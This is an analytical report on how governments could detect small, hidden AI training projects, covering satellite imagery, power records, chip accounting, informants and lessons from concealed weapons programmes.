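Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt of power for each H100-equivalent, so a site with 100,000 of them draws about 100 megawatts (MW). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of roughly this size and larger, which are often as big as tens or hundreds of football fields. In satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, an analyst can see the main halls, the substation, rows of backup generators and much of the cooling equipment. Few places other than heavy industrial plants and large cryptocurrency mines use this much electricity day and night.

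A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. It sheds its heat through an array of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a tower array beside a small building anomalous. But the country had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in the government's 2018 survey, nearly all of them below that size, so well over 100,000 smaller buildings have a cooling tower. An analyst has to judge by the size of the array, since ordinary buildings tend to have smaller units on the roof.

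At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 megawatt, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that stand on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same equipment. At 100 H100-equivalents, or 100 kilowatts, the whole data centre would fit in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units have the same shape as ordinary commercial air conditioning. Sixteen H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home.

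The table's data centre counts come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim (2023). Their range for sites above 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval and probably too low, because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. The building counts are the shares that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, multiplied by the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States. The compute column assumes 40% utilisation.

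| H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute in a year | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Some of the data centres above 10 MW; heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide; factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Up to 30,000 data centres worldwide; about 180,000 US buildings with central chillers |
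| 100 | 100 kW | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide; about 2.5 million US buildings with packaged air conditioning |

An intelligence agency could check 1,325 data centres one by one. It could not do the same with 2.5 million buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the training-compute threshold in the American state laws within a year. A site a tenth as large could exceed the EU's threshold in the same time, and satellites could not reliably find it.

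Better algorithms will move more projects into the range where detection fails. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. At sixfold, it will take 100 in two years and seven months. Chips are also getting more efficient. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing capacity of about 1.02 million H100s and 824 MW of power for its computers. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold more than 12,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, which depend on how much power a site uses, so the amount of compute that fits below any given detection limit will keep rising as chips improve.

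Some proposed agreements set hardware limits in this range. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* would require licences from about 100 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* from about 1,000. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration above 16 H100s. The first two would also ban clusters from about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively, sizes at which satellites would be far more useful.

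### How well satellite images work

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster, much like the sites that house many small projects.

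Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit lies. The test included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. The economics of cooling towers are a separate reason to expect the program to have trouble between 5 and 10 MW. The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it covers. If there were twenty, a program that missed 14% of such sites would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

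They don't give a false positive rate either, which may matter more in a nationwide search. If an agency ran the program on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the agency would have 10,000 suspects, more than seven times the highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter for large sites, followed by other evidence, which seems sensible.

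A government can afford the images themselves. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing all of Belgium once would cost about $460,000 at the lowest price and $9 million at $300 per square kilometre. The cheapest images may not be sharp enough, since the small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Free images are good for following construction over months, but a small project often needs no new building.

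### What Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search for AI data centres. The search begins with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data-centre map. Researchers then buy satellite images and read planning documents. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they often list the number and size of diesel generators.

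The researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew only the county, and they could narrow the search that far only because somebody had written about the project. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts and measures its cooling equipment:

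power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The figure in a permit was almost the same. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where the researchers had them. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

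Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. For now, the design is a reason to doubt that one classifier would recognise every site above 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure dates from November 2025 and measures computing power rather than the number of chips, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map of these facilities covered 45% of global AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Later that month, the map contained 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of electrical power for computers, an average of about 157 MW each.

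The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI is a small group using public sources, and it tripled its coverage in a year, so a government with legal powers could presumably do better. But the gains came from large sites, which attract reporters and generate paperwork. Epoch AI warns that it may never hear of some obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 MW (100 times the size of a 1 MW site) could add up to a significant amount of compute.

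### Chips without a known owner

An authority can also compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number that known companies own. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide (78%) to identified companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to everybody else, including smaller companies that researchers can identify and owners they can't.

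These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the dataset converts each model of chip into H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported Epoch's earlier world total in the same unit, at just over 15 million. A newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may be considerably lower.

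Epoch AI calculated who owns the 15.7 million chips from manufacturers' revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates of who bought what, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership data. For example, Nvidia said that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and researchers divided that share among them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI "traced" the chips to their owners, but nobody followed individual chips. The figures for China exclude smuggled chips. The dataset lists rented chips under the cloud provider, not the AI company renting them, and it doesn't record where any chip is.

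After allowing for other identifiable owners, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is much less reassuring about small projects, because a million H100-equivalents could make up 62,500 clusters of sixteen. The estimates for the large companies are also far too uncertain to reveal a gap of a few thousand chips, let alone sixteen.

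### Electricity records, aircraft and heat sensors

Electricity companies can add information about sites that look ordinary from above. A data centre's power use stays high and steady, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and hospital campuses can have similar loads. So can cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges can have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive power signature at 100 kW, where a data centre is one of millions of mid-sized customers.

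They argue that electricity records and satellite images are independent, so an authority can narrow the search by combining them. Suppose that images wrongly flag 1% of ordinary buildings and power records wrongly flag 5%. If the errors were unrelated, both methods would flag only 500 ordinary buildings in a million. But the errors are partly related. A supermarket's refrigeration, for example, requires both rooftop cooling equipment and a steady supply of electricity, so both methods could easily flag it. Combining them would still help, but it would wrongly flag more than 500 buildings in a million.

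Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and resolve details a few centimetres across. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to identify the exact type of cooling equipment. Such footage may confirm whether a suspected site of a few megawatts is used for computing. It is less useful at 100 kilowatts, where the cooling equipment can be an ordinary air conditioner like those on other buildings.

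Thermal sensors can show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop running. It rates this as feasible within a year, though it describes no trial. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu says its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, which means each pixel covers about 12 square metres. A 2,000-square-metre data centre would fill about 160 pixels, enough to show which parts of the roof are hot, while a 12-metre container would fill two or three. An analyst could see that the container was warm but would have little basis for saying why.

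Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, but they have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, and think they would be most useful for checking for underground facilities. They do not estimate how small a site the sensors could detect.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Both kinds of satellite can be used without approval. Aircraft need permission to enter the country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can forbid. A treaty body facing an uncooperative state would therefore depend heavily on satellites, which Koopmanschap and Barten trust only for large sites.

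Privacy law may limit the search for small projects, even though most are within reach of their own country's police and finding them doesn't require foreign consent. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that aiming a thermal imager at a private home to look for the heat of cannabis lamps was a search, and that police needed a warrant for it. Police need evidence about a particular address to get a warrant, so American police couldn't scan whole neighbourhoods of homes this way in the hope of finding an unknown AI project.

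### Sites that somebody has deliberately hidden

The size limits so far assume that operators do not try to hide their sites. If operators do try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it could hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest such sites would be difficult to hide. They describe their treatment of the subject as incomplete and highly uncertain.

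Their estimates could also be too pessimistic. The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open-source study, and further work might lower it. Intelligence agencies may also have undisclosed sensors and methods, so 10 MW may not be a firm limit for a national government, which might do well at 3 or 5 MW. That possibility gives much less reason to expect success at 100 H100-equivalents, because an agency would need some outward difference between the site and an ordinary building, and public research hasn't found one. Even if a secret method could rule out 99% of the 2.5 million similar American buildings, 25,000 would remain, and a hundred teams each inspecting one building every working day would need a year to visit them all.

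*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspicious sites. It predicts that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip will remain useful even if a developer spreads its work across fairly small clusters. For a small project, the first lead will usually have to come from a person or a sales record. Once investigators have an address, they can use the same weak signals much more effectively. A steady load of 100 kilowatts is common among commercial customers but would be hard to explain at a three-person consultancy.

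## What can informants and intelligence services find out?

The people working on an AI project know what they are building, and a flatmate, an investor or the firm that sold them the servers might know too. Any of them could tell an authority about a project that satellites would miss, such as one with sixteen chips in a building that looks like a shop. Police forces and intelligence services also follow money, read what researchers publish and pose as buyers. They have found hidden weapons programmes in these ways, though often years late, and have also convinced governments that weapons existed when they did not.

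### Eight methods for hidden projects

Scher asked how governments could check that nobody was doing AI research banned by an international agreement. He considered three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret programme with good security and unknown data centres. A well-known company that mostly obeys the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might continue banned work. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might also continue, perhaps out of conviction. If these researchers make progress at all, he expects it to come slowly, from many people each contributing a little, or from a wholly new method.

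Scher's catalogue has 28 mechanisms, but most are of little use against a project nobody knows about. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to chips that inspectors already monitor, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight concern hidden projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering on known targets and then on unknown ones. Interviews, search warrants, public orders from national leaders, lie detection and sting operations rank below these.

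Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against hidden projects. This conclusion rests on an informal weighing of costs and benefits rather than a trial, and it relies largely on precedents from weapons control. Scher concedes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

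All eight methods also work better if the project is illegal. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. The people who carried on would stand out more. At present, early-stage work on a few chips is legal almost everywhere, so an informant usually has no offence to report and police have no grounds for a warrant. The exceptions are projects that involve a crime, such as chip smuggling or a plan to hurt people.

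### Protecting and paying people who report

The chance that somebody reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has the same chance of reporting it in any year, and they decide independently, then

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

Suppose each member of a project has a 2% chance per year of reporting it. A project with 500 people would almost certainly produce a report within a year, while a team of five would have a 26% chance of producing one within three years. Nobody knows the true rate, and the calculation probably overstates the chance for small teams because it assumes members act independently, whereas five friends who share a cause will tend to stay quiet together. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about secret work inside AI companies, a leak is also more likely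 when more people know the secret and when the secret is more dramatic. Both factors make a leak from an early-stage project less likely, since it has few people and no dramatic secret yet.

Scher models rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. That programme pays only when the penalties exceed $1 million, which is more than many small groups own, so a fixed reward from public funds would suit small projects better. An authority could offer $250,000, half the price of sixteen H100s. The total cost would be modest because the authority would rarely have to pay. Paying staff to sort through mistaken and malicious tips would cost more.

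Scher also recommends anonymous channels, protection against retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families. Existing protections mostly concern employment. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at frontier developers. A volunteer in an unpaid group has no job to lose and is more likely to fear the other members, or prosecution for having helped. Promising immunity to people who come forward early might therefore encourage more reports than banning dismissals would. Landlords, relatives and suppliers may also notice something odd, and they need protection too.

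### Payments, shipments and publications

Financial intelligence means searching payment records for signs of an activity. Scher suggests using it to detect chip rentals and hiring. If investigators already have a name, they can ask a bank whether that person paid a cloud provider or a server reseller, and then ask that company what it supplied. This takes little effort and is usually reliable. It works much less well for finding unknown projects, because a payment of $58,000 to a cloud provider, a month's rent for sixteen H100s, is routine for a software firm. American banks already filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year without looking for AI projects.

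Trade records can reveal even small shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. But C4ADS had a consistent pattern of repeated shipments to work with, and a project that legally buys two servers once leaves no such pattern. C4ADS also didn't publish its findings until September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment.

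Police have stopped small consignments too. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, law enforcement disrupted alleged attempts to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard supercomputers containing H100s and, separately, fifty H200 chips. Fifty chips is only about three times as many as in the sixteen-chip cluster. Exporting the chips was itself illegal, so investigators did not have to work out what anyone planned to do with them.

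The agencies that collect intelligence are often not the ones that enforce chip rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States make export-control enforcement a top intelligence priority and set up a joint team of analysts from the Commerce Department and the intelligence services. The team would pass leads on smuggling to enforcement officers and, where relevant, to companies. It would mostly pursue big smuggling networks, but it could also help local police trace the origin of servers they find.

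Scher expects that people who reject a ban might reveal their projects by publishing results or organising events, especially if they believe in what they are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. It takes few resources, since the material is public and software can do much of the reading. Monitoring publications suits Byrnes's scenario better than searching for hardware, though a reader could find the right paper and fail to see why it matters.

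AI may make it harder to gather intelligence without human sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future (2026)*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and widely available, and will also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. That seems plausible for small projects, whose electronic traces are already hard to tell apart from those of ordinary developers.

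### Interviews and undercover purchases

Interviews require few resources and work best on people the authorities have already identified. Scher proposes that officials ask researchers whether they have done restricted work since the ban, perhaps with the researchers' home government supervising to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a similar right to question staff. A skilled interviewer can check a person's answers against their travel, purchases and colleagues' accounts. But a small team may provide only two or three accounts to compare, and its members may all have agreed on the same story.

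Lie detectors add little for now. The American National Research Council found in 2003 that the polygraph had no good scientific support as a screening tool. In its example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even on generous assumptions about accuracy. Scher thinks weak signals could still prompt further investigation, but in this example investigators would have to clear 200 innocent people for every spy caught.

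Undercover officers can pose as customers to test whether sellers make the required checks. In 2007, investigators for the US Congress ran a similar test on the nuclear regulator by applying for a licence to buy radioactive material in the name of a company that existed only on paper. The regulator issued the licence within 28 days. A chip regulator could test resellers and cloud providers in the same way. This would take only some staff time, and the regulator would learn which ones to retrain or penalise without having to find any bad customers.

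Officers can also pose as sellers or recruiters. Scher suggests this for catching researchers willing to join an illegal project and chip owners willing to supply one. The method finds only those who respond, and a court may throw out a case if officers talked somebody into a crime. A careful group of friends that needs no new members or equipment will probably never meet an undercover officer. But small groups that overhear an offer or learn of a sting can come to distrust strangers, which slows their recruitment and makes it harder for them to find a supplier.

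### How many people have the skills?

If only a few hundred people could run a dangerous project, an authority could keep in touch with each of them. A researcher on MIRI's technical governance team takes this idea seriously in a post. The post's quoted estimates of the number of relevant people vary enormously depending on who counts as relevant.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
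| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About a million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The MIRI post gives a gut estimate that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. At that rate, the time before a sixteen-chip cluster could pre-train a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would triple, from 3.6 years to about eleven. Watching those 500 people could therefore help delay this result substantially, but the rest of the field would still reach it.

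The claim that few people have the necessary skills is much weaker for the projects a low-resource actor is likely to attempt than for advancing the frontier. Many graduate students and software engineers have the skills to post-train an open-weight model, and they can follow published code. Barnett's catalogue of innovations also includes several that small academic teams developed on a handful of chips. The number of people who could carry out such projects is probably between the 70,000 who go to conferences and the millions with basic knowledge. An authority cannot interview that many people, and it has no good reason to, since nearly all are harmless.

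A reader of MIRI's post asked how the plan would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money, weapons and experience in defying governments. A MIRI researcher replied that member states would try to keep chips from cartels, that frontier expertise is rare, and that social pressure would discourage experts from joining. This reply is fairly convincing for a project that tries to build a superintelligence from the current frontier, but less so for a cartel that wants to adapt a downloaded model for fraud, which one or two competent engineers could do.

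AI research assistants weaken the claim further. The MIRI post said that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI progress, but warned that this could soon change. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that most AI research needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are capable enough at research. A list of 500 names would be of little use once that happens.

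If the group uses a company's hosted AI system, the company can partly compensate by scanning the group's requests for signs of restricted research. AI companies already run classifiers to detect other banned uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research without much difficulty. Proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be much harder. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips sends no requests to any company, so this monitoring works only while hosted systems are clearly better than downloadable ones.

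### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed public scenario with a hidden AI project is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes forecasts about AI. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. The plan assumes that either side may cheat, so a large part of the analysis is about what cheating could achieve.

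In one branch of the scenario, the forecasters assume that a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half that goes into AI research. The forecasters also estimated that if China competently diverted compute starting a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence.

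Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, uses a round figure near the top of that range. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by AI systems improving AI. The hidden project is slow because it has so little compute. The deal also restrains improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project could copy any that were published.

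The forecasters think somebody would very likely detect a project of this size. They are more confident about 2040, when better lie detectors and new ways to inspect computing work should settle the question. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project, but under a different plan, in which governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. In *Plan A*, a post on further work by one of the scenario's authors, Larsen (2026) says that the team had differing intuitions about hidden projects and remains substantially uncertain.

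This is a state-sized project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than 31,000 times as large as a sixteen-chip cluster. At a kilowatt per chip, it would draw about 500 megawatts, and it would need construction crews, guards and a large technical staff for years. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a single hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a project this large would presumably need several sites, each with its own people who might talk. A good chance of finding such a project is almost no evidence that anyone could find five people with two servers.

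The argument from slow progress doesn't apply to low-resource actors either. A hidden state programme is trying to overtake a world with hundreds of times its compute, whereas a low-resource actor may only want a capability that others had some years earlier. Alexander acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal that works without trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He wants the deal to achieve its purpose before that happens.

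Even a very thorough search would miss enough chips for many small projects. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% of 200 million H100-equivalents would be two million, enough for 125,000 clusters of sixteen. MIRI's post gives a more optimistic guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a determined search, enough for 625 to about 31,000 such clusters. That number would fall as chips wear out.

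The MIRI post also discusses a "shadow" project, in which an authority gives a supervised team the same resources as a suspected hidden project and watches how far it gets. The post expresses mixed feelings about this, because a shadow project aimed at superintelligence might itself be dangerous. Shadowing a small project is cheaper and safer. A team with sixteen H100s could post-train each new open-weight model and measure what it can then do. Officials would learn more from this than from testing the model as released.

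### Three weapons programmes that stayed hidden

Governments have much more experience with secret weapons programmes than with secret AI projects. Of the well-known cases, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, comes closest to being a low-resource actor, although it was rich for one. It had around 10,000 members in Japan and a small group of trained scientists who worked on weapons.

Aum's biological work began in 1990 and failed repeatedly. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials treated it as a nuisance. Nobody fell ill because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Scientists identified the anthrax years later in a sample that officials had kept.

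The chemical work went further, and in June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By the end of that year, they had found traces of sarin production in soil near the cult's compound, where residents had complained of fumes. Police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but on 20 March the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands.

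Aum Shinrikyo left many signs. Former members talked, a lawyer who had opposed the cult was murdered, and two groups of neighbours complained. The police were slow to connect these signs and wary of acting against a registered religious body. American officials told the Senate in 1995 that they had not been monitoring the cult at all.

Iraq's case is almost the reverse, because the programme was huge and international inspectors were already in the country. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, which employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong, while scientists did undeclared work in nearby buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq mainly used large electromagnets to enrich the uranium, a method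 Western analysts regarded as obsolete, so few of them were looking for it.

Officials had warnings about Iraq's intentions. An American manufacturer told customs officers about an order for capacitors that could be used in a nuclear detonator, and an undercover operation led to arrests at Heathrow airport in March 1990. But officials learned little from this about the enrichment plants. They learned of the electromagnets in 1991, after the Gulf War, when an Iraqi engineer defected and inspectors caught a convoy of trucks moving the equipment. By then the programme had run for about nine years.

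Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a much smaller organisation. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. A colleague there, Frits Veerman, had warned superiors about him, but Khan was not prosecuted at the time, and Veerman later lost his job. Khan's network, with a few dozen central figures and suppliers in several countries, sold centrifuge technology to Iran from 1987 and later to North Korea and Libya. With the help of informants, British and American intelligence services understood much of the network by about 2000. The seizure of a cargo bound for Libya in October 2003 broke it up.

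| Programme | Size | What exposed it | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | A small group of scientists in a large movement | Smells, soil samples and its own attacks | About five years |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Thousands of staff at several sites | A defector, then inspectors with post-war powers | About nine years |
| Khan's sales abroad | A few dozen central figures, plus suppliers | Informants, surveillance and a seized cargo | About sixteen years |

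People or physical traces exposed all three. In Aum's case and Khan's, the authorities received a useful warning years before they acted on it, so collecting more intelligence would not necessarily have helped. An office that receives a tip about a small AI project needs someone with the technical knowledge to assess the tip and the authority to follow it up.

### Small centrifuge plants and the mistake over Iraq

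In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist and physicist R. Scott Kemp challenged the idea that supply controls and intelligence can contain this kind of technology. After reviewing centrifuge development in twenty countries, he argued that nearly every state could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. A plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year might draw about 100 kilowatts, the same as a hundred H100s, and fit in an ordinary industrial building.

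Kemp's evidence comes from what states were able to build, but some did far worse than his argument might suggest. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan and still never had a working enrichment plant. A country with few good engineers can fail to build technology that is within its reach, which gives intelligence services extra years to notice. Kemp concluded that governments should pay more attention to why states want bombs. With small AI projects, too, hardware reveals little and motives matter a great deal. But an authority can study the motives of two hundred states much more easily than those of two hundred thousand programmers.

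Intelligence services can also report things that don't exist. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British and American services reported that the country still had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. Some reports had reached London third-hand. The Butler Review of the British intelligence, published in July 2004, found that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources, and that ministers and officials had lost sight of how thin the evidence was.

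The Butler Review also traced part of the error to the failure before 1991, when analysts underestimated Iraq and so were inclined to assume the worst the next time. An oversight body that missed one dangerous AI project might likewise start to see harmless small clusters as threats. Informants' reports therefore need independent checks, particularly when the informant is paid. Scher also warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

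### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Weapons programmes and hidden AI projects both start small and depend on people who may talk and suppliers who keep records, but AI projects give investigators less evidence. A private group with a stock of nerve-agent precursors has few innocent explanations for it, and highly enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. A downloaded model and two servers would not stand out, because thousands of legitimate firms have the same. AI work produces no smell or soil contamination, and a project can copy its results to another country in an afternoon.

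AI projects can also move faster than nuclear ones. Investigators had nine years to discover Iraq's programme and sixteen to break up Khan's network, while a small team can post-train a strong open-weight model in weeks. An informant who took a year to decide whether to speak would still have been early in Iraq's case, but would often be too late to stop an AI project. However, most low-resource actors have no state to protect them, so local police can visit within days of a good tip. Many also ask for help online, publish their code or boast about their results, which nuclear engineers rarely did.

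A more basic problem is that the historical record contains only programmes that somebody discovered. Suppose every hidden programme has a 5% chance of exposure each year, so that the average one lasts twenty years. A historian looking back over the first twenty years would know of only 64% of them, and those would have lasted about nine years on average. The historian would conclude that secrecy fails more than twice as fast as it really does. The record would also omit any group that gave up undetected or succeeded at something nobody traced back to it.

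Chip smuggling is one of the few areas where researchers have tried to estimate how much goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found that indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total was 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public evidence therefore covers about 45% of the median estimate, or between a fifth and nearly all of the total across the interval. This trade was worth billions of dollars, and reporters and prosecutors were actively pursuing it. Nobody has a comparable count of known cases for estimating how many hidden AI projects with a dozen chips exist.

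## When do weak early signs justify action?

An oversight body that doesn't know how many hidden projects exist cannot estimate how likely a particular small cluster is to house one. It knows only that the probability is low and that by the time it has proof, it may be too late to act. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what action officials plan to take and how soon they will lose the opportunity to take it.

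### Five illicit sites among 20,000

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose a country has 20,000 small computing sites, and five of them break a law against dangerous AI work. A test, perhaps based on sales records and power use, flags 95% of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about five illicit sites and 200 innocent ones, so a flagged site has about a 2% chance of being illicit. Real results would be worse, because no published method comes close to this accuracy for a site with sixteen chips.

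The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign at an illicit site ÷ chance of it at an innocent site)

The odds that a site is illicit start at about 1 to 4,000. A positive test result multiplies them by 95, which gives about 1 to 42. Suppose the authority then looks for an independent second sign that is 20 times more likely to appear at illicit sites than at legitimate ones. A flagged site that also shows this sign has odds of about 1 to 2, or a 32% chance of being illicit.

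Requiring the second sign also means missing some illicit projects. If 60% of illicit sites and 3% of innocent ones show it, the authority clears nearly all the innocent owners but drops two of the five illicit projects, leaving about three illicit sites and six innocent ones.

The result depends heavily on the number of illicit sites, which nobody knows. The table shows the result for other numbers of sites and the effect of adding a third sign as strong as the second.

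| Illicit sites among 20,000 | After the test | After a second sign | After a third sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 9% | 66% |
| 5 | 2% | 32% | 90% |
| 50 | 19% | 83% | 99% |

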